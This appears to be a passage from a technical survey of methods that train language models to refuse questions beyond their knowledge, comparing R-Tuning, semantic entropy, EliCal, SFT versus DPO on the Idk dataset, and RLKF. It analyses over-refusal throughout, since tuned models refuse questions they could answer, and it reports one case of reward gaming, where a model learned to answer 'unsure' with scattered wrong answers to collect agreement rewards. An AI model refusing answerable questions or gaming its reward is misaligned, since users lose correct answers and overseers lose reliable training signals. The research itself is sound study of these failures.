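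They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). They asked for single-sentence answers in one set of experiments and answers of a few words in another. To score the models, they proposed the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). In terms of the shares of correct and wrong responses,

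$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{P_w^2 + (1 - P_c)^2}{2}}.$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gets everything right scores 0, one that gets everything wrong scores 1, and one that always refuses scores about 0.71. Because $1 - P_c$ includes refusals as well as errors, losing a correct answer raises the score more than avoiding a wrong one lowers it. If a model gets 60% right and 20% wrong and refuses the other 20%, a small drop in correct answers raises the score twice as much as an equal drop in wrong answers lowers it. This weighting suits a general assistant better than a medical one.

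The averages were these, with semantic entropy in two versions that differ in the model used to judge entailment:

| Setting | Untuned | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa) | Semantic entropy (Llama-3-70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, training datasets | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Sentences, held-out datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, training datasets | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
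| Short answers, held-out datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

When answers are full sentences, grouping them by meaning is essential, and the model that judges meaning must be good at it. On these answers, R-Tuning-U did far worse than no tuning, and semantic entropy did slightly worse than no tuning when the judge was DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The choice of method matters much less for short answers, where R-Tuning-U beat R-Tuning and came close to semantic entropy.

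For sentence-length answers on the training datasets, semantic entropy gives an AED 30.1% lower than R-Tuning-U does and about 9% lower than R-Tuning does. Tjandra and colleagues report the 30.1% as their largest reduction in "hallucination rates", but it is a drop in AED.

With the larger judge, semantic entropy beat R-Tuning in 23 of the 26 pairings of a training set with a held-out test set. But it had an advantage, because its threshold was chosen as the best of nine on graded questions, while R-Tuning had nothing to adjust. When Tjandra and colleagues plotted all nine thresholds, semantic entropy still led on sentence answers, but no method clearly led on short answers. They also found that tuning can hurt on easy datasets. On sentence answers to held-out TriviaQA questions, every tuned model did worse than the untuned one, which already got about 80% right. Tuning could therefore prevent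 few errors and risked losing many correct answers.

Agreement labels did less well in a later comparison. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained two models on ParaRel with each kind of label and tested them on three other datasets. Their reliability score combines two F1 scores, one for answering the questions the untuned model got right and one for refusing those it got wrong.

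| Labels | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | Qwen2.5 7B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| R-Tuning-U | 47.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |

No kind of label is consistently best, and all three produced severe over-refusal. Llama's share of correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 68.4% to between 20% and 26%. Asking the untuned models to state whether they were sure gave higher scores on TriviaQA (55.0 and 59.9) than any of the three kinds of label. ParaRel is probably a poor dataset to generalize from, because its questions come from a small number of templates. But if semantic entropy were a much cleaner signal, these results would probably show an advantage for it.

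Both kinds of entropy also treat partial knowledge as ignorance. If a model gives ten different birthdays for Einstein, all in 1879, the entropy is at its maximum and the model is trained to refuse, even though every answer has the right year. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) train models to give the most specific date or place that at least 16 of 20 samples support, and to say "I don't know" only if there is none. This raised accuracy on date questions by 9 to 42 points across four models, though a correct but vaguer date counts as right.

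### When the model is consistently wrong

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the errors that agreement misses. It calls a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if the answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all match its meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors, so agreement labels should get worse at finding unknown questions as models improve.

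Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates correct answers from wrong ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the score was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies has almost no entropy. They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, using correctness labels. These scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when trained on one dataset and tested on another. The activations therefore contain some information about these errors that the sampled answers don't.

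Reasoning before answering seems to make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On a set of mathematics problems, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.38 to 0.51 with reasoning on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. A reasoning model would thus have fewer unknown questions, but labeling by agreement would mark a larger share of them as known. The benchmarks consisted of mathematics and exam problems, and the results may differ for factual recall.

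Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, compared training without an answer key to training on correctness labels and detected no difference for any of six small models, even though a key catches every consistent error. Instead of sampling, they used the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's single most likely answer, which takes less computation. They trained the models to say "I'm not sure" where this average was low, then compared them with models trained on correctness labels that attempted about the same share of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% of the attempted answers were wrong with the log-probability signal and 14.9% with the labels, down from 44.5% before tuning.

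These tests could have missed a moderate difference, because the models attempted as few as 8% of the 700 test questions. Still, the result suggests that identifying the training questions a model gets confidently wrong does little to help it detect new ones, at least with 700 training examples. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that confidently wrong answers made up most of the remaining errors.

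### Agreement first, then a few correctness labels

Because agreement labels are easy to produce but miss errors the model makes consistently, it makes sense to use many of them and add a small number of correctness labels. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called EliCal, which trains a model to output a confidence score before it answers. Whoever uses the score decides when to refuse.

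The first stage covers about 568,000 questions from five datasets. For each one, the model gives its most likely answer $\tilde{r}$ and $k = 20$ samples $r_1, \ldots, r_k$. The training target is the share of samples that agree with $\tilde{r}$,

$$c_1(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(r_i, \tilde{r}),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. The second stage continues training on just 1,000 questions, with sampled accuracy as the target. Both stages minimize the squared difference between the predicted score and the target. The original weights stay frozen, and only a small set of added weights learns, so that the training doesn't damage the model's ability to answer.

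Ni and colleagues tested the scores on five datasets that they had kept out of training. The average AUROC, multiplied by 100, was as follows:

| Model | Agreement measured by sampling | First stage only | 1,000 correctness labels only | EliCal, 1,000 labels | All correctness labels, no first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.2 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
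| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.1 | 72.9 | 79.6 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 81.5 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal comes within about two points of training on more than 500 times as many. Neither agreement nor the 1,000 labels gets close alone. The labels seem to matter most where agreement is misleading. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a training dataset whose questions require combining several facts, agreement gave Qwen2.5 7B an AUROC of 55, hardly better than chance, and EliCal raised it to 82. On TriviaQA, agreement alone reached 90 and EliCal reached 88.

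The gain is smaller for Llama 3 8B. EliCal scored only two points higher than direct sampling on average and did worse on two of the five held-out datasets, although sampling needs far more computation at test time. EliCal's first stage also needs a lot of computation, since it draws 20 samples for each of half a million questions. But with only two samples per question, its held-out average for Qwen2.5 7B was 84.8, no worse than with 20.

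Most of the training and held-out datasets consist of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, so the transfer between them is less impressive than it looks. MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. On MMLU, EliCal still outperformed training on correctness alone when both used all the correctness labels, which is the best evidence that the agreement stage teaches something more general. The count of 1,000 labels somewhat understates how many were used, because Ni and colleagues also used the graded test questions from the training datasets to choose which version of each model to keep.

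Turning the score into refusals also requires a cut-off. When Ni and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions, they set the cut-off for each dataset using correctness labels for 20% of its test questions. A developer working in a new domain wouldn't have those labels, and the right cut-off can differ between domains even when the score ranks answers well.

Training without correctness labels is harder when agreement is used as a reward during training instead of as a fixed label. An and Xu have a model write ten answers to each question and say "sure" or "unsure" after each one. An answer earns a reward if the model says "sure" and at least five of the ten share its meaning, or if it says "unsure" and fewer than five do. When this was the only reward for content, the model learned to say "unsure" almost every time. Because training also changes the answers, the model can earn the full reward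 by giving scattered wrong answers and saying "unsure" after each one. Adding a reward for correct answers stopped this, and the model's reliability on held-out TriviaQA questions kept rising as An and Xu gave that reward more weight.

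## The Idk datasets: supervised refusal against preference optimization

Most of the methods above teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning, which makes a single target response to each question more likely. When the target is a correct answer, this discourages refusal only indirectly, because a higher probability for the answer leaves less for every other response. A preference pair gives a more direct signal because it includes both the response to give and the one to avoid. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training the same model in several ways on one set of labelled questions.

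### Building the dataset

Cheng and colleagues built their Idk ("I don't know") dataset from about 79,000 TriviaQA questions, using Llama-2-7b-chat. The model answered each question ten times at temperature 1.0, and a script checked whether each response contained the correct answer, a test that matches human grading about 90% of the time. The knowledge threshold was 1.0, so a question counted as known only if all ten responses were correct. For known questions, the target was one of the model's own correct responses. For all others, it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the scope of the model's knowledge. Because these targets depend on the model's own responses, each model needs its own Idk dataset.

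This threshold is at the opposite end of the scale from the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used for Absolute. A question the model gets right nine times in ten is treated as unknown and has a refusal as its target, just like one it always gets wrong. Even a question it gets right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of producing the ten correct answers in a row needed to count as known.

Of the 11,313 test questions, 45.05% were known by this standard. Zhu and colleagues treat this figure as the untuned model's accuracy when they report the loss from replacement on TriviaQA, but it is only the share of questions the model answered correctly all ten times. Its accuracy must have been higher, because some of its answers to the other questions were also correct, so the true loss of correct answers was larger than the 16 points their figures imply.

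### The four knowledge quadrants

Cheng and colleagues sort responses into four "knowledge quadrants". The first half of each quadrant's abbreviation shows whether the model recognizes the state of its knowledge, and the second half shows whether it has the knowledge. IK-IDK ("I know that I don't know") is a justified refusal, and IDK-IK ("I don't know that I know") is an over-refusal.

| Response | Known question | Unknown question |
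|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | IK-IK | IK-IK |
| Refusal | IDK-IK | IK-IDK |
| Wrong answer | IDK-IDK | IDK-IDK |

Their main score, the truthful rate, is the share of all questions that end in a correct answer or a justified refusal:

$$T = \frac{N_{\text{IK-IK}} + N_{\text{IK-IDK}}}{N}$$

A correct answer counts as IK-IK even when the question is labelled "unknown". Relabelling the test questions with a stricter threshold, without changing the responses, can therefore only raise the truthful rate or leave it the same, because correct answers still count and more refusals count as justified. The truthful rate also treats some over-refusal as justified, such as when the model refuses a question it would have answered correctly nine times in ten.

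### Training on preference pairs

The preference training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on half of the Idk dataset in the ordinary way. This warm-up teaches it the wording of the refusal.
2. Sample several responses from the warmed-up model to each question in the other half.
3. Build the preference pairs. On a known question, a correct response beats the refusal. On an unknown question, the refusal beats a wrong answer that the model generated.
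4. Train the warmed-up model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

The pairs are close to on-policy when the last step begins, but they stay fixed while the model changes. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model being trained assigns to response $y$ on question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability under a frozen copy of the warmed-up model. The change in a response's log-probability since the warm-up is then

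$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss, averaged over the pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the scaled difference between the two changes into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before the loss flattens out. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the preferred response, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.01.

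The added term is there because DPO alone can make the model less likely to produce the preferred response. The DPO part of the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If training doubles the probability of a preferred refusal and halves that of the wrong answer, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the refusal becomes half as likely and the wrong answer an eighth as likely.

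Cheng and colleagues saw something like this in practice. Without the supervised term, the model sometimes failed to write the refusal correctly, and its truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below the 66.93% of the untuned model when prompted to admit ignorance. Adding the term with $\alpha = 0.01$ raised the rate to 77.89%. Scoring may account for some of the gap, because the script recognized refusals by their wording and would count a garbled one as a wrong answer. On data built with a threshold of 0.5, the model wrote its refusals correctly without the supervised term, and adding it lowered the truthful rate by about two points.

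The warm-up may matter for a related reason. In preference training for safety, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other abilities. Refusals generated by the model itself had neither effect. The Idk refusal is also human-written, but the warm-up makes it more probable before DPO begins.

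### Better discrimination or a different threshold?

The table gives the number of test questions in each quadrant. For best-of-ten, the model writes ten responses and a reward model picks one.

| Training | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Over-refusals | Wrong answers | Total correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3,232 | 5,225 | 2,177 | 679 | 8,457 |
| DPO | 4,446 | 4,366 | 1,132 | 1,369 | 8,812 |
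| Best-of-ten | 4,341 | 4,592 | 1,304 | 1,076 | 8,933 |

The split between over-refusals and wrong answers rests on different evidence for each method. For the supervised model, published percentages confirm the count of 2,177 over-refusals. For DPO, the split comes from a chart, but even if the two counts were swapped, over-refusals would still fall and wrong answers would still rise. The best-of-ten split comes from OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, the code released with the paper. The figures appear there under a file name for the supervised model, but they match the paper's best-of-ten results exactly.

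The DPO model made 355 more correct decisions than the supervised model, a gain of about three percentage points. Its behaviour changed much more, with over-refusals nearly halving and wrong answers doubling. It attempted 1,904 more questions, getting 1,214 more right and 690 more wrong. The supervised model is still preferable if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

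A change of threshold could account for part of the gain in correct decisions. The supervised model refused 65% of the questions when only 55% were unknown, so almost any push towards answering might have helped. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. Let $R_u$ be the refusal rate on unknown questions and $R_k$ the rate on known ones, and let $z$ convert a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

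$$d' = z(R_u) - z(R_k)$$

measures discrimination. A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often has a $d'$ of 0. If the model's inclination to refuse follows normal curves of equal width for known and unknown questions, moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ the same.

The supervised model refused 84% of unknown questions and 43% of known ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.18. The DPO model refused 70% of unknown questions and 22% of known ones, for a $d'$ of 1.30. DPO therefore improved discrimination slightly, but mostly changed the threshold for refusing. If the supervised model's threshold were moved until it also refused 22% of known questions, it would refuse about 66% of unknown questions instead of DPO's 70%, a difference of roughly 250 questions.

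Best-of-ten is also at 1.30, so its higher truthful rate probably reflects a better-placed threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't. These estimates come from single training runs, and the result also depends on the settings. With larger values of $\alpha$, DPO's truthful rate was between 75.55% and 76.68%, only one or two points above the supervised model's 74.75%.

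### Best-of-ten, PPO and hindsight relabelling

Best-of-ten picks a response using a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. It had the highest truthful rate on TriviaQA, 78.96%, but the model must generate ten responses to every question a user asks.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the same reward model during training instead. The language model samples new responses as it learns, and PPO makes those with high rewards more likely. The trained model's truthful rate was 76.47%.

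Hindsight relabelling makes the threshold something a user can set. Cheng and colleagues built ten versions of the dataset, with knowledge thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and added one in which every target was a refusal. In front of each question they placed an instruction giving a "knowledge expression confidence level", defined as

$$\text{level} = 1.1 - \text{knowledge threshold}.$$

They then fine-tuned one model on all the versions together. If the model had answered a question correctly six times in ten, the target is a correct answer at a level of 0.6 (a threshold of 0.5) but a refusal at a level of 0.1 (a threshold of 1.0). The model can therefore learn to associate the number in the instruction with a degree of caution. Users can set the level to 0.1 if they can't tolerate errors, or to 1.0 if they would rather have more answers.

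At every threshold, the relabelled model had a higher truthful rate than a supervised model trained separately for that threshold. At the strictest threshold, its truthful rate was 75.91% against 74.75%, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers, 27.36% against 28.57%. The relabelled model therefore does not fix over-refusal at a given threshold, but its threshold can be changed with a new prompt instead of a new training run.

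### Changing the threshold, the model and the source of the labels

When Cheng and colleagues raised the knowledge threshold for supervised tuning, the model gave fewer correct answers and more justified refusals, and the truthful rate kept rising. They conclude that a high threshold helps a model tell what it knows from what it doesn't. The truthful rate favours strict labels, however, so its rise is weak evidence for this conclusion. The fall in correct answers is easier to interpret, since it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the test questions.

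Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, used two thresholds to avoid training the model to refuse everything it is unsure of. Below the lower threshold, the model learns to refuse. Between the two, it learns to give the correct answer and avoid its own wrong ones. Above the upper threshold, it learns to give the correct answer and avoid refusing. Their loss combines cross-entropy with a contrastive term, which pulls the model's internal representation of an example towards that of a good response and away from that of a bad one.

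They varied the lower threshold for Llama-2-7b-chat, with these results in per cent of all questions:

| Result | Lower threshold 0.5 | Lower threshold 0.7 | Lower threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: correct answers | 42.7 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| TriviaQA: justified refusals | 34.5 | 40.9 | 57.9 |
| TriviaQA: truthful rate | 77.2 | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Natural Questions: correct answers | 29.8 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
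| Natural Questions: justified refusals | 32.4 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| Natural Questions: truthful rate | 62.2 | 67.2 | 63.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the truthful rate on TriviaQA, but it lowers the share of questions the model answers correctly by more than five points. At 0.9, that share is less than half of what it is at 0.7. The threshold thus affects the number of correct answers at least as much as switching from supervised tuning to DPO does.

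With a threshold of 0.7, the TriviaQA results are close to DPO's. When Li, Huang and colleagues kept only the contrastive term for questions between the two thresholds, the model still got 36.5% right, compared with 28.0% for their supervised baseline. This suggests that much of the over-refusal DPO removes comes from the rule that nine correct answers out of ten aren't enough to count a question as known. A developer could also leave such questions out of training. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) include a baseline that keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, because they consider labels near the boundary too noisy to learn from.

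After supervised tuning, the truthful rate rose with model size, from 74.75% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 75.35% for the 13-billion model and 80.55% for the 70-billion one. The largest model also attempted about 66% of the questions, compared with 35% for the smallest, and had higher answered precision, at 87% against 83%. But it already knew more of the answers, so the figures don't show whether its self-knowledge was better. Cheng and colleagues also chose its final checkpoint differently, because the one with the lowest validation loss refused too many known questions.

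To test whether the labels have to come from the model being trained, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on datasets made from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan 2. With Mistral's labels, the truthful rate fell to 69.00% and the share of correct answers fell from 28.57% to 18.35%. With Baichuan's, they fell to 61.92% and 8.85%. This seems to strongly support Kang and colleagues' finding that "unknown" has to mean unknown to the model being trained.

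But both of those datasets also contained many refusals, which Cheng and colleagues blame for the model's reluctance to answer. The $d'$ measure helps separate the two causes. With Mistral's labels it is 1.13, only slightly below the 1.18 for the model's own labels, so nearly all of the damage came from a shift towards refusal. With Baichuan's labels it is 0.95, a clearer loss of discrimination. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, which would explain why borrowed labels are still so informative.

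### Held-out questions

The models trained on TriviaQA were also tested on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 8,857 from ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities that no model can know. The table below gives the scores in per cent, and its last row shows the scores that the labels imply for a model that refuses every question.

| Method | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: correct | Justified refusals | Truthful rate | ALCUNA: refusals |
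|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 | 91.67 |
| Supervised | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 | 98.01 |
| DPO | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 | 98.08 |
| Best-of-ten | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 | 98.32 |
| PPO | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 | 92.66 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 | 98.96 |
| Always refusing | 54.95 | 0 | 75.35 | 75.35 | 100 |

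On Natural Questions the order reverses, and supervised tuning beats DPO by more than three points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training making the model more likely to answer. The model doesn't know the answers to three-quarters of these questions, so refusing more often tends to raise the truthful rate, and a model that refused every question would beat every method in the table. The reversal therefore doesn't show that supervised tuning generalizes better.

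Compared with the prompted model, DPO, best-of-ten and PPO all gave more correct answers and more justified refusals. A change in the threshold for refusing would normally raise one and lower the other, so these models seem to have learned something about their own knowledge that carries over to a new dataset. However, Natural Questions is fairly similar to TriviaQA, since both consist of short factual questions. Supervised tuning and hindsight relabelling gave many more justified refusals but fewer correct answers. Results on ALCUNA do little to distinguish the methods, because the prompt alone made the model refuse 92% of the questions.

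On Natural Questions, Li, Huang and colleagues report 67.2%, nearly seven points above their supervised baseline of 60.3%. Cheng and colleagues' version of that baseline scored 69.92%, higher than either figure. Li, Huang and colleagues used a different learning rate and trained for two epochs (passes through the data), while Cheng and colleagues trained for up to ten. The two versions of the baseline differ by almost ten points, which is more than most of the gaps between methods.

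### The same contrast in later work

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They sampled ten answers to each question, used a knowledge threshold of 0.7 and tested on 3,000 questions, 60% of them known. Besides DPO, they tried contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which needs no frozen reference model, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO's loss is the ordinary supervised loss plus a weighted preference term,

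$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where the odds of a response with probability $\pi$ are $\pi/(1-\pi)$.

The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all questions. "Prompted" means the model also received two examples and an instruction to admit ignorance. ScienceQA, a set of science questions, was not in the training data, and half of its questions were unknown.

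| Method | Unprompted: correct | Justified refusals | Prompted: correct | Justified refusals | ScienceQA, prompted: correct | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| Supervised | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 24.0 | 35.5 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 28.1 | 35.7 |

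Without a prompt, the supervised model, which served as DPO's reference, refused 82% of the unknown questions. After DPO, the rate fell to 14%. The DPO loss here had no supervised term, which may be part of the reason, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Supervised tuning had the highest truthful rate in this setting, 67.1% compared with 60.0% for ORPO, although Song and colleagues describe ORPO as the leader.

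The ScienceQA results are better evidence for preference training. CPO and ORPO gave more correct answers than the supervised model and slightly more justified refusals, which a change of threshold can't easily explain. DPO gave many more correct answers than the supervised model, but its rate of justified refusals was nine points lower. VizWiz uses blurred or obscured photographs, and refusing is the only acceptable response. DPO refused 82.8% of its questions, compared with 84.3% for the untuned model with a prompt and 95.6% for the supervised model. This test can't detect over-refusal, so the most cautious model scores best.

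Developers also use DPO as a general training stage, with preference pairs that mostly don't concern the limits of a model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage, declined questions it should have declined. On most kinds of question, this rate tended to rise through supervised tuning and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On questions with missing context, however, it dropped sharply during supervised tuning. Neither supervised tuning nor DPO therefore has a fixed effect on refusal, and the choice of examples and pairs probably matters more than the loss function.

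## Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Instead of using DPO, a developer can train a reward model on preference pairs and use it to score any response from the language model, even to questions with no answer key. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Hongshen Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). RLKF resembles the PPO version of Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Its main addition is preference pairs built from unlabelled questions in the domain where the model will be used.

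Developers usually train reward models on people's judgements of how helpful a response is, and by that standard a refusal is about as bad as a wrong answer. Such a reward encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The judgements are also the same for every model, so they can't reflect which questions a particular model can answer.

### Two rules for building pairs

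RLKF aims for a reward model whose score $s$ ranks the possible responses to a question $x$ in this order:

$$s(x, y_c) > s(x, y_r) > s(x, y_w)$$

Here $y_c$ is a correct answer, $y_r$ a refusal and $y_w$ a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues worked mainly with arithmetic problems, which a calculator can check. The model answers each problem several times, and the number of correct samples decides which pair the problem contributes:

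| Correct samples | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None | Refusal | Wrong answer |

If the model gets a problem right three times in ten, RLKF's preference pair ranks a correct answer above a wrong one and includes no refusal, whereas Cheng and colleagues would have made refusal the preferred response. RLKF therefore teaches refusal only on problems the model missed every time. Because no pair ranks a refusal on a partly known problem, the reward model has to infer that ranking from problems the model always got right or always got wrong.

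Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) fill this gap with a different method, also called RLKF, in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*. When some samples are right and some wrong, they rank all three kinds of response. Their labels combine three signals: a comparison with the known answer, the agreement between samples, and the output of a small classifier run on the model's internal activations.

The second rule covers questions without reference answers. Xu and colleagues applied it to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using only the questions. Let $N$ be the number of samples, $N_s$ the size of the largest group that agree on an answer, and $t = \lceil N/2 \rceil$. The preference pair ranks $y_a$, an answer picked at random from the samples, above a refusal if $N_s > t$ and below it if $N_s < t$. With five samples, $t$ is 3, so four matching answers put $y_a$ above the refusal, two put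 it below, and exactly three produce no pair. As with other labels based on agreement, an error the model makes consistently becomes a preferred response. Picking $y_a$ at random also adds some noise, because when four of five answers match, there is a one-in-five chance that the preferred response is the one that differs.

### From pairs to a policy

The reward model starts as a copy of Llama-2-Chat 7B, the same model that RLKF later trains. It learns first from general helpfulness pairs and then from the new pairs, with the loss

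$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward, $y^{+}$ the preferred response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. Two equal rewards give a loss of 0.693. If the preferred response scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.127. Liang and colleagues also start both models from the same copy, so that the reward model can draw on the same knowledge as the model it judges.

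PPO then trains the language model $\pi$ to write responses $g$ that earn a high reward $R$ on prompts $p$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\, g \sim \pi}\big[R(g \mid p)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' distributions of responses differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This stage needs no answer key, so the prompts can include GSM8K questions. The current model generates the responses, but the reward model learned which questions count as known from samples of the original model. If PPO changes which questions the model can answer, those labels become outdated, and they are hard to correct once the reward model has learned them.

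PPO can reinforce refusals only if the model sometimes produces them. Llama-2-Chat does so readily when prompted to be cautious. For models that rarely refuse, Liang and colleagues add the first few tokens of the preferred response to some training prompts, which leads the model to complete refusals it might never have started.

### The reliability score

Xu and colleagues evaluate models with a reliability score, a different measure from the combination of F1 scores that An and Xu use under a similar name. It averages accuracy, $P_c$, and the share of responses that aren't wrong, $P_c + P_r$:

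$$\text{Rel}(\alpha) = \alpha\,(P_c + P_r) + (1-\alpha)\,P_c = P_c + \alpha P_r$$

A refusal is thus worth $\alpha$ of a correct answer, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. For the headline score, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the share of questions the model attempts, $1 - P_r$, which gives

$$\text{Rel} = P_c + P_r(1 - P_r).$$

On arithmetic questions, the model trained with RLKF answered 31.9% correctly and 11.9% incorrectly, and refused the other 56.2%. Its score is 0.319 + 0.562 × 0.438, or 56.5 out of 100.

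The term $P_r(1-P_r)$ is largest when a model refuses half the questions. Past that point, replacing a wrong answer with a refusal lowers the score. If the RLKF model had refused every question it got wrong, its score would have dropped from 56.5 to 53.6. An and Xu give the extreme case of a test made up only of unanswerable questions, where a model that refuses them all scores 0, while one that refuses half and invents answers to the rest scores 25.

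At lower refusal rates, the score can reward refusing at random. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and then starts refusing a random share $r$ of them, its score becomes $(1-r)(a+r)$, which peaks at $\left(\frac{1+a}{2}\right)^2$ when $r = (1-a)/2$. A model with 25% accuracy can therefore raise its score from 25 to 39 without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

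Several later papers use the score anyway, including *UniKnow* (2025) and *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025). Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) also use it in *BARREL*, which keeps the ordering of RLKF but replaces the reward model with fixed rewards. They report 61.5 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, against 39.3 for a baseline that got 38.4% of the questions right and almost never refused. Random refusals could have raised that baseline to 47.9, so more than a third of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. Better refusals are a plausible explanation for the rest.

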